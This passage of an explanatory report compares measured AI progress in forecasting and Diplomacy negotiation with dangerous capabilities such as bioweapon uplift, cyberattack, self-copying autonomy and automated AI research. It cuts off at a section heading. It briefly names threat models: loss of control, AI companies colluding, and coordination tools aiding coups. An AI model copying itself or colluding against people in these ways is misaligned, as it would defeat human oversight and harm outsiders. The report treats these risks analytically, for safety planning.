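# Measured progress in AI coordination skills and dangerous AI capabilities, 2022 to 2026

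## What is being compared and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can forecast events, bargain, and draft statements that both sides of a dispute will accept. They can also find flaws in software, answer laboratory questions about viruses, and work for long stretches without supervision. Researchers have published tests of all these abilities since 2022, and the results bear on whether AI will become good at helping people coordinate before it becomes good at things that could cause a catastrophe.

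The question comes from "differential technological development", an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in his book *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues explain in the post announcing their preprint on the subject that people typically use the concept to argue for speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied similar reasoning to particular uses of AI in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's staff have written much of the case for caring about the order in which AI capabilities arrive.

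### Why the order might matter

The argument has three premises: coordination skills could reduce the danger from advanced AI, they help only if AI systems develop them and people adopt them in time, and deliberate effort can change the order in which AI systems develop abilities.

The argument that coordination skills are protective starts with competition between developers. Those who fear losing a race have reason to move fast, even if all of them would prefer to go slowly. Good forecasts could help them anticipate what is coming, and a forecasting system that rivals all trust could align their expectations. Automated negotiators could search many more possible deals than human delegations have time for, and could handle confidential information that neither side would disclose to the other. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that these tools would help laboratories and nations find and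 commit to alternatives to racing.

The same tools could do harm. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* lists price-fixing, collusion between AI companies against everyone else, and coup plots among the things that confidential coordination could make easier. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats. Forethought favours only carefully chosen versions of the technology, but admits that it does not yet know which versions are best. A model's skill at bargaining therefore reduces danger only if the bargains are good for people who are not party to them.

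Timing matters because AI changes quickly, and its abilities may be quite different after a delay of a few months. Adoption also takes time. Governments and companies are the likely users of forecasting and planning tools, and Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) points out that someone inside such an organisation has to risk their own reputation on a new tool before the organisation will use it. Trust has to come from a track record, which takes time to build.

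Sceptics can also point to one of the trajectories in Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), in which AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough in automated AI research produces vastly more capable systems in a short time. Institutions would then be much as they are today, and coordination tools would have had no time to spread. Forethought doubts that this will happen, arguing that technology rarely advances in large jumps, that current systems already seem close to powering important changes, and that uptake can be swift once quality is high enough. This is still a guess, and Forethought expresses more confidence that the order of events matters than about what that order will be.

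Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt name several ways to change the order: collecting specialised training data, building tests that developers can aim at, writing the software that turns a general model into a working tool, directing computing power to chosen uses, and removing obstacles to adoption. One group can do most of these without anyone else's consent, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually requires many parties to agree. They think these methods might speed up uses with an obvious market by only weeks or months, and neglected uses possibly by years.

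Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discusses the objections. Commercial investment may dwarf philanthropic efforts, or those efforts may only displace work that companies would have done anyway. Later models may make today's tools obsolete. Work on helpful applications might also speed up AI progress in general, though Forethought judges that risk very small for something like a negotiation tool, which is far from core AI research. On this view, even a short-lived lead could matter if it comes at a critical moment. Nobody has measured how large a lead such efforts can produce, so this is the least tested of the three premises.

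### The two groups of abilities

A *coordination skill* is an ability that helps separate parties foresee outcomes, reach agreements or settle disputes. Four such skills have a public record.

- **Forecasting** means putting probabilities on future events. It belongs here because parties who expect different futures find it hard to agree on what to do about them.
- **Negotiation** means reaching a deal with a party whose interests differ. The board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances, tests it together with strategy.
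- **Mediation** means helping other people to agree, with no stake of one's own.
- **Strategic judgment** means anticipating how rivals will act and react, in a crisis for example, and choosing accordingly.

A *dangerous capability* is an AI model's ability that could contribute to mass harm if someone misused it or if people lost control of the model. In biology, the fear is that a model could guide someone through making a pathogen that could start a pandemic. In cybersecurity, the fear is that a model could carry out or assist attacks on computer systems, including the theft of other AI models. Autonomy is a model's ability to pursue long tasks without human help, including copying itself to new machines and conducting AI research.

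The dangerous capabilities include AI research as well as weapons because AI research could speed up the development of the others. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which its author labels work in progress, calls it the most worrying capability because progress would probably become extremely fast once AI can fully automate AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes the point at which AI agents have strong research and engineering abilities as a "natural deadline" for having safeguards ready. If that is right, autonomous AI research is the capability that coordination skills most need to come before, since it could shorten the time left for dealing with the others.

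This report groups abilities by their expected use, though most of them have more than one. Cyber skill helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Autonomous research could be used to make AI safer. Forecasting skill is equally useful for scheming and for negotiating peace.

### Four kinds of evidence

Most published evidence compares a model's benchmark score with a human baseline. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a model and a group of virologists might answer the same 100 questions about laboratory procedures. Benchmarks are easy to repeat with each new model, so they give the longest records. However, the questions may leak into training data, and a high score on questions about a job doesn't show that a model can do the job.

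A live contest compares AI systems with people in an event whose outcome nobody knows beforehand. In a forecasting tournament, for example, the organisers score the AI and human entrants once the events have happened. No model can have memorised the answers, but contests are rare, and how strong the entrants are varies from one to the next.

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. To measure it, researchers might assign novices at random to work with or without a chatbot and then count how many in each group complete a laboratory procedure. Such a trial comes closest to measuring what someone misusing the model could do that they could not do without it. But it is slow, and the model tested may be out of date by the time the results appear.

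The remaining kind is a developer's or government's threshold finding. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A company might test a new model, conclude that it could substantially help a novice make a weapon, and apply the promised safeguards. Such a finding is a judgement that draws on other evidence, and a cautious developer may make it because it cannot rule the danger out. It can still have serious consequences. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests should halt certain work, and that other developers should be told. Coordination skills have no counterpart, because thresholds exist to trigger safeguards, and skill at mediation, for example, does not call for safeguards in the same way.

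### Human baselines

A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. A model that scores 60 on a hypothetical 100-question test could be above or below the human baseline, depending on which people took the test and under what conditions.

| Who sat the test | Conditions | Average score | The model, at 60, is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | No reference material | 40 | above human |
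| Specialists | Five minutes a question, no reference material | 55 | above human |
| Specialists | As long as they like, with internet access | 75 | below human |

The model is the same in every row, but a headline writer could truthfully report either that AI beats humans or that it trails experts by 15 points, depending on the row.

Group size also matters. Suppose only six specialists took the test in the last row, and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average specialist's score would then run from about 59 to 91. That range includes the model's 60, so the data would not show whether the model scores below the average specialist.

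Published tests often leave out what a reader needs to make this check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting language-model benchmarks. Of these, 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, says that a report should describe the baseline's number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any important differences from the AI's version of the test. Under the standard, a developer with no baseline should explain why and supply some other point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025 with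 the standard and found noticeable gaps.

### Scaffolds, saturation and validity

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, search, memory or a fixed procedure. If asked for the chance of a coup, a bare model answers from what it learned in training. With a scaffold, it might search the news, look up how often coups have happened in similar countries, and average several estimates. Scaffolding can raise performance a good deal, so a score measures the model and scaffold together. Two results a year apart may differ because the model improved, the scaffold improved, or both.

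*Saturation* is the point at which systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, made this precise. Let s₁ be the best model's score as a fraction of full marks, s₅ the fifth-best, and n the number of questions. They compute

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

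SE is the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores, and R is that difference as a multiple of SE. The index approaches 1 as the difference becomes small relative to SE. On a 400-question test where the top score is 95% and the fifth is 93%, R is about 0.27 and the index is about 0.93, which is in the highest of the five bands used by Akhtar and colleagues. If the fifth model scored 70% instead, the index would fall below 0.01. Because models can also bunch together at low scores, their definition also requires scores near the test's apparent ceiling. They call it stagnation when scores bunch together but aren't near that ceiling.

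By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied showed saturation. That count depends on how the index treats test size. The index uses √n in place of n, which deliberately inflates the uncertainty so that very large tests do not dominate. With n, the index in the 95-and-93 example drops from 0.93 to 0.24. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the two versions across their set, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

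Reaching human level on a test is different from saturating it. If people average 60% and the best models score between 65% and 85%, the models are above the human baseline, but the test still separates them from one another. Once a test saturates, its flat scores can't be used to tell whether progress has slowed.

*Validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A multiple-choice negotiation test, for example, might mostly reward careful reading. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were distinct abilities and the tests captured them, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. One widely reported test of social bias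 ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias.

That result complicates any comparison between coordination skills and dangerous capabilities. If many tests largely track one general ability, a forecasting score and a biology score may rise together because that ability improved, and an apparent lead for one may result from which humans supplied the baseline. But Desai and colleagues studied only single-exchange tasks that software could score. A week-long negotiation or a multi-stage cyber attack may draw on abilities that their data could not capture.

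### Limits of the comparison

This comparison can use only public evidence, and developers know more than they publish. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines, says companies resist sharing information about capabilities for competitive, intellectual-property and public-relations reasons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, holds that tests of weapons-related capabilities should take place in secured laboratories in coordination with governments. The public record on biology may therefore omit the most informative results. A foreign ministry that tried out an AI negotiator would also have reasons not to disclose the trial.

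Benchmark scores also don't directly measure effects in the world. Anthropic notes that real-world impact often lags behind what impressive scores suggest, and Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The lag probably differs between coordination skills and dangerous capabilities. An agreement needs at least two parties who trust the tool enough to act on it, and often an institution to enforce the result. An attack may need only one person, who still faces practical obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, but does not have to persuade an adversary to use the same software. Coordination skills could therefore match dangerous capabilities on tests and still take longer to affect the world.

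## AI forecasting against superforecasters and professional forecasters

Forecasting is probably the easiest coordination skill to score, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The most important human baseline is the *superforecaster*, a person selected for a sustained record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. By autumn 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve within months.

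### The Brier score

A single forecast is hard to grade. If someone gives a ceasefire a 70% chance and it never comes, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Researchers therefore average over many forecasts, usually with the Brier score:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the forecaster's probability for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions:

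| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the two sides sign a ceasefire by June? | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Will the government fall this year? | 0.2 | No (0) | 0.04 |
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | 0.7 | No (0) | 0.49 |

The Brier score is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and perfect forecasts would score 0. Nearly all of this forecaster's score comes from the rate cut, because squaring the errors makes confident mistakes count heavily.

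Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score close to 0 on whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so a 0.10 on one set of questions may take more skill than a 0.05 on another. Some recent results use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √BS), where BS is the Brier score. Higher is better on this index, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. The forecaster in the table would score 57.6.

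### Early claims from backtests

The early claims of human-level AI forecasting came from *backtests*, in which researchers ask a model about past events that occurred after its training data ended. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news before answering, and reported accuracy close to that of human crowds. Later that year Long Phan and colleagues claimed to have beaten the crowd. On 177 old questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, their system's Brier score was 0.0934 and the crowd's was 0.0952.

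That lead appeared only after they recalibrated the system's probabilities but not the crowd's. Without recalibration, the system scored 0.0999. Halawi reported that the result did not replicate on a different set of questions. The sample was also too small to establish so narrow a lead. If the difference between the system's and the crowd's scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the standard error over 177 questions would be about 0.0075, four times the lead.

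Backtests also suffer from leakage, which live tests avoid. A search engine set to return only articles from before a certain date may still return a page that its publisher has since updated with the answer. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested the possible effect on his own system. Its Brier Index on prediction-market questions rose by 7.1 points when it could see the market prices, and by 14.0 points in total when it could also search pages from after the forecast date. He used four layers of filtering to keep such pages out of his main test, and an audit put the remaining leakage at 1.5%.

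### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs the best-known live benchmark. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, introduced it, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the version in use since October 2025. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions of two types:

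- **Dataset questions.** Software writes 250 of these from public time series. One asked whether riots in the Philippines over a coming 30-day period would exceed their average for the previous year.
- **Market questions.** The other 250 come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by a given date.

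The overall score gives the two types equal weight. One leaderboard is for models without tools, and the tournament leaderboard allows any scaffold. New entries wait 50 days before joining the main leaderboards so that enough questions can resolve.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and recent models have answered entirely different ones. To compare them, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For a market question in the tournament, difficulty is the squared error of the market price. If the market gave 80% to an event that didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% has a squared error of 0.49 and an adjusted score of 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15, which is better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model that splits every score into a part due to the forecaster and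 a part due to the question.

In October 2025 the superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (after the institute had converted scores back to the usual scale). The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, released two years before it, scored 0.131. The median public forecast had already dropped from second to 22nd within a year. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year, at which rate they would match superforecasters in November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028).

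The systems that narrowed the gap combined strong models with scaffolds. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe two that tied for second place in early 2026, 0.017 points behind the humans. Cassi AI's software broke each question into sub-questions, searched for recent material, filtered it, and collected forecasts from several models. Another model then reviewed the reasoning and chose the final forecast. xAI used a simpler scaffold, giving search tools to a preview of its Grok 4.20 model and averaging eight of its forecasts.

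Murphy removed parts of his own system to see which ones mattered. Removing web search lowered its score on the Brier Index by 4.6 points, and removing a running summary of the evidence lowered it by 3.0. Replacing the main model with weaker ones lowered it by 2.3 to 3.0. A forecasting score therefore depends about as much on the scaffold as on the model.

AI models appear to have matched superforecasters somewhat earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Cassi's latest system was the top AI entry. A test of the hypothesis that it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which means roughly that if they were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values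 between 0.14 and 0.16.

None of these is low enough to rule out equality, but that does not show the forecasters are equal, because with few enough questions the test would not detect even a clearly worse forecaster. The institute says only that parity is likely, and that its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead. It also reports that AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and that Cassi's system was now the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

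### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus runs contests in which people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, so their results can be compared without adjusting for question difficulty. A team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of ten leading bots, which Metaculus chooses based on their results on other questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus pools each team's answers, taking the median on yes-or-no questions, and then computes a head-to-head score.

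On a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals' probability for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave an event a 72% chance, the professionals gave it 80%, and it happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.72/0.80), or about −10.5. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series.

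| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no improvement relative to the professionals over the first four seasons. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the first quarter of 2025 for Metaculus, suggest that the introduction of multiple-choice questions hurt the bots' performance that season, and that the professionals may have improved with practice and better AI research tools.

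The bots' score against the professionals had jumped by spring 2026, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. Even at the bottom of that range, the bots would have trailed by only a quarter as much as in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers (3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), though Metaculus warns that these subsamples are small.

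In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, and in the summer four did. Pooling forecasts helps bots up to a point. In the spring, the best individual bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowered the score, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08.

An organisation that relied on one bot in early 2026 would probably have had slightly worse forecasts than one that hired a Metaculus professional, but it would have paid far less. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Parties to a negotiation could afford to ask such a system hundreds of questions, whereas they might commission only one or two forecasts from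 people.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate competition, open to the public, that rewards entrants for keeping their forecasts accurate for as long as possible. Wilson and Bash report that a simple bot built on OpenAI's o1 model came 25th of 617 in early 2025. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the Cup that ended in September 2025. In spring 2026 a bot from another start-up, Preseen, came third, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. A bot won it on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

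A single Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck strongly affects any placing. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and bots can keep updating their forecasts without getting bored. Wilson and Bash warned against treating the 25th-place finish as proof of 95th-percentile skill. The bots' rise over about six seasons is harder to explain by luck, and it is consistent with the results of the contests against professionals.

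de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind on this evidence. A year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and in August 2026 he judged them close. He has been working with Preseen, so he is not a neutral observer.

### How well the parity finding stands up

Many of the objections to ForecastBench come from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects comments from a survey that the institute published in February 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, which gives it a commercial interest in how AI compares with them, but its objections deserve checking on their merits.

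The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, in July 2024. They could not update their forecasts, and they had none of the AI research tools that forecasters use now. 2026 systems are compared with this panel indirectly, through a chain of intermediate models, and the institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

An analyst writing as Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether the mix of questions could explain the result. The humans' 57 resolved market questions differ from the models' questions in how certain the market was about the answer, and most forecasters do better relative to the market when it is unsure. Correcting for this difference moved the superforecasters' adjusted market score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the mix of questions doesn't explain the result. However, 57 questions is a small sample for any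 claim about human skill. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December.

**Questions that reward access to data.** A program can look up decades of inflation figures faster than a person can, and half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series like these. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the resolved questions are weighted towards dataset questions and short time horizons. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, but notes that Cassi's system also outranked the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment could still point to a large human lead on market questions.

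Developers can enter new systems every two weeks, while the superforecasters had one try. If a system worse than the superforecasters has a 5% chance of beating their score by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such independent systems does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real entries are not independent, because many use the same underlying models, but repeated attempts still clearly bias the comparison in AI's favor. The institute acknowledges that rankings may shift as more questions resolve. Several developers have systems that score close to the human level, so a single lucky entry is a poor explanation for near-parity, though it could still explain first place.

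Forecasters on the tournament leaderboard see the market's price from about ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus calculated that in August 2026 a forecaster who only repeated the price would have scored a Brier Index of 70.93 on market questions. Superforecasters, who also saw prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

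Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This test used the market price on the due date, which is slightly more accurate than the price forecasters saw. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus reports their results without the correction, on the grounds that other people had singled them out beforehand. This justification is weak for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high ranking on much of the same data.

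The institute had itself disclosed that models copy prices. It told Dominus that the current market price is the right standard for tournament systems because they have tools. That is reasonable for a contest, but it means that parity on market questions shows that Cassi and the superforecasters add a similar, small amount to a price that already contains the judgement of many people.

A foreign ministry weighing a confidential offer has no market price to use. In Murphy's backtest, his system scored 77.1 on market questions without access to prices, compared with 81.5 for a baseline that simply used the price. That score is respectable, but the gap suggests that AI forecasts will be weaker on questions that no market covers.

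A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that the human baseline is the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of its members. A system that matches that median may therefore be better than a typical superforecaster. In Metaculus's individual rankings for spring 2026, however, most professionals outscored every bot. Differences in the people and questions could explain the conflict, and a new superforecaster round should help to settle it.

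The Metaculus contests are better evidence than ForecastBench. Their professionals forecast in the same season as the bots, and there was no clear difference between the two groups in two consecutive seasons. Together, the contests and ForecastBench support the conclusion that AI roughly equaled skilled human forecasters on short-range questions by mid-2026, but they do not yet show that AI is ahead.

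It is also unclear how far AI could surpass human forecasters. Alexander discusses a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already near the limit of what can be predicted and much of the remaining uncertainty is chance. He thinks the next year or two will show whether scores level off. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, but this does not settle the question. Alexander attributes such gains partly to speed and diligence, since a bot can search hundreds of markets for mispriced bets while a person has time for only a few.

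### The forecasts that policy needs most

Governments and companies usually also want to know what would happen if they acted, often years ahead. There is much less evidence on how well AI answers these questions, but AI forecasting companies already have customers. Mantic, for example, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

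A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the chance of a border clash next year if two states sign a treaty. Such forecasts are useful in bargaining, where each side must compare the deal with its alternatives. In November 2026, Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff. They told him they had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because the models misunderstood the task. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. A benchmark to measure this was still "a few months" away.

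Unlike a conditional forecast, a *causal forecast* predicts whether the treaty itself would change the risk. If states mostly sign treaties when tensions are already falling, clashes would be rarer after treaties even if treaties did nothing. A forecaster could then get the conditional probability exactly right and still mislead a minister about whether to sign.

*From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) shows that a good forecasting record is not enough evidence that a model can predict the effects of an action. The study tested specialised time-series models that predict sales from past data. When shops raise prices in response to strong demand, their records show high prices alongside high sales. More data of this kind made the sales forecasts more accurate but did not make the models better at predicting how a price change would affect sales. Extra data helped with that only when prices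 did not respond to demand. The result may not carry over to language models, which can reason about why a price changed.

One possible remedy is to condition on more facts. A forecaster could estimate the chance of a clash with and without the treaty while holding fixed the level of trade, the party in power and recent troop movements. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for software. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

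Such a study is hard to do because history can't be rerun with one thing changed. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) therefore use Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. They give a forecaster a report on a game in progress, change one thing in a copy of that game, and let both versions run on. The difference between the two shows the true effect of the change. A game is much simpler than diplomacy, but this method can test causal forecasts directly.

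Long-range forecasting is harder to test because the questions take years to resolve. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. The record is short even for human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this. The contest announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* will be a modest test, since it is open to AI agents and its questions resolve by the end of 2027.

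Until such results are available, users have to decide how much to trust a forecast that nobody can check. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 1% and Preseen's at 2.2%. Alexander supports efforts to bring about such a treaty, and he discounted both answers because he thought these systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he also admits that he rejected the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his view of the world, and political leaders would be at least as tempted to do the same.

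Forecasts of AI progress would be the most useful ones for deciding when safeguards have to be ready, but they have a poor record. Both superforecasters and AI systems have repeatedly predicted slower progress than occurred. In the survey published in February 2026, for example, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench's human baseline by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. AI had probably reached parity five months later, though parity is a lower bar than a clear win.

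Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which may fail when a field is accelerating. Some of the experts Alexander consulted see no special problem. They think errors about AI are so closely linked that several years of underestimates amount to one wrong guess about the overall pace, and the next error could be an overestimate. Simply telling a forecasting system to assume rapid progress doesn't seem to help. Institute staff told Alexander that the system then raises its estimates on every AI-related question without working out what rapid progress would imply for each.

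## Playing Diplomacy, from Cicero to general language models

The board game Diplomacy tests prediction, tactics and persuasion together. In 2022, Meta's Cicero system easily beat the average player in an online league, though its success seems to owe more to its tactics than to its messages. Researchers have since tested general language models mostly against other AI systems, so it is hard to tell how much AI has improved at the game.

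### The rules that matter

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one European power and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 provinces. Players who hold more centres can keep more armies and fleets. A player who reaches 18 centres wins. Otherwise the game ends in an agreed draw or at a turn limit.

Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, and then everyone gives orders at once. All units are equally strong, so dislodging a defender takes support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. For example, England might promise that its fleet in Norway will support a German fleet moving into Sweden. Germany must order the move before it learns whether England kept the promise, and the rules set no penalty for breaking it.

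### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

A chess program can become very strong by playing against itself. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, who built Cicero, explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that this fails in Diplomacy because the program may learn habits that human allies don't share. One of their earlier programs was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several people. They therefore kept Cicero's planning close to human behaviour, which it learned from 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of them with messages.

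Cicero's planner first predicted what the other players would do. It began with a model that imitated human play, given the board and the conversation so far, and then shifted the prediction towards moves that would benefit the player in question. Formally, it assumed that each player i picks a strategy πᵢ to maximise

U(πᵢ) = u(πᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here u is the strategy's expected value given what everyone else does, and τᵢ is the imitation model's prediction. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the strategy departs from that prediction, and λ sets how heavily departures are penalized. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the solution gives each move a probability proportional to τ × exp(u/λ).

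Suppose an ally has promised to support Cicero. The imitation model gives an 80% chance that the ally will keep the promise, but keeping it is worth 0.3 to the ally and breaking it is worth 0.5. The planner then estimates the chance of support at 77% when λ is 1 and 35% when λ is 0.1. Cicero could therefore give less weight to a promise that the ally would gain by breaking, without needing a separate lie detector.

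The planner then chose the move that scored highest against these predictions, after a small penalty for moves that didn't fit the conversation. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw and pulls back its own fleet. If England sends a hostile reply, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes first. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero leave two territories exposed, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place.

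A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote Cicero's messages. Cicero gave it an *intent*, made up of the move Cicero planned to make and the move it would request from the recipient. Cicero requested the move that was best for itself among those the recipient would plausibly make. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the model on old messages that software had labeled with the moves each message implied. Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version when the turn ended.

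Finally, filters removed bad messages. One, a set of 16 classifiers, caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another removed messages that contradicted the intent, and a third removed those that would worsen Cicero's position, for instance by revealing an attack to its target. Even before filtering, experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

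### The 2022 league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. Meta did not tell these players that they were facing an AI in those games. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

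Cicero more than doubled its opponents' average score, but that makes its performance look better than a comparison with an equal share does. If the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, an equal share is 14.3%, and any points Cicero gains above that lower the average of the other six players. Cicero scored about 1.8 times an equal share.

The human baseline was also modest. The players had joined an online league, and most played fewer than five games. Negotiation turns lasted five minutes, which gave people little time to develop complicated plans or notice odd messages. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and expect longer formats to be harder for AI.

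### Tactics or communication?

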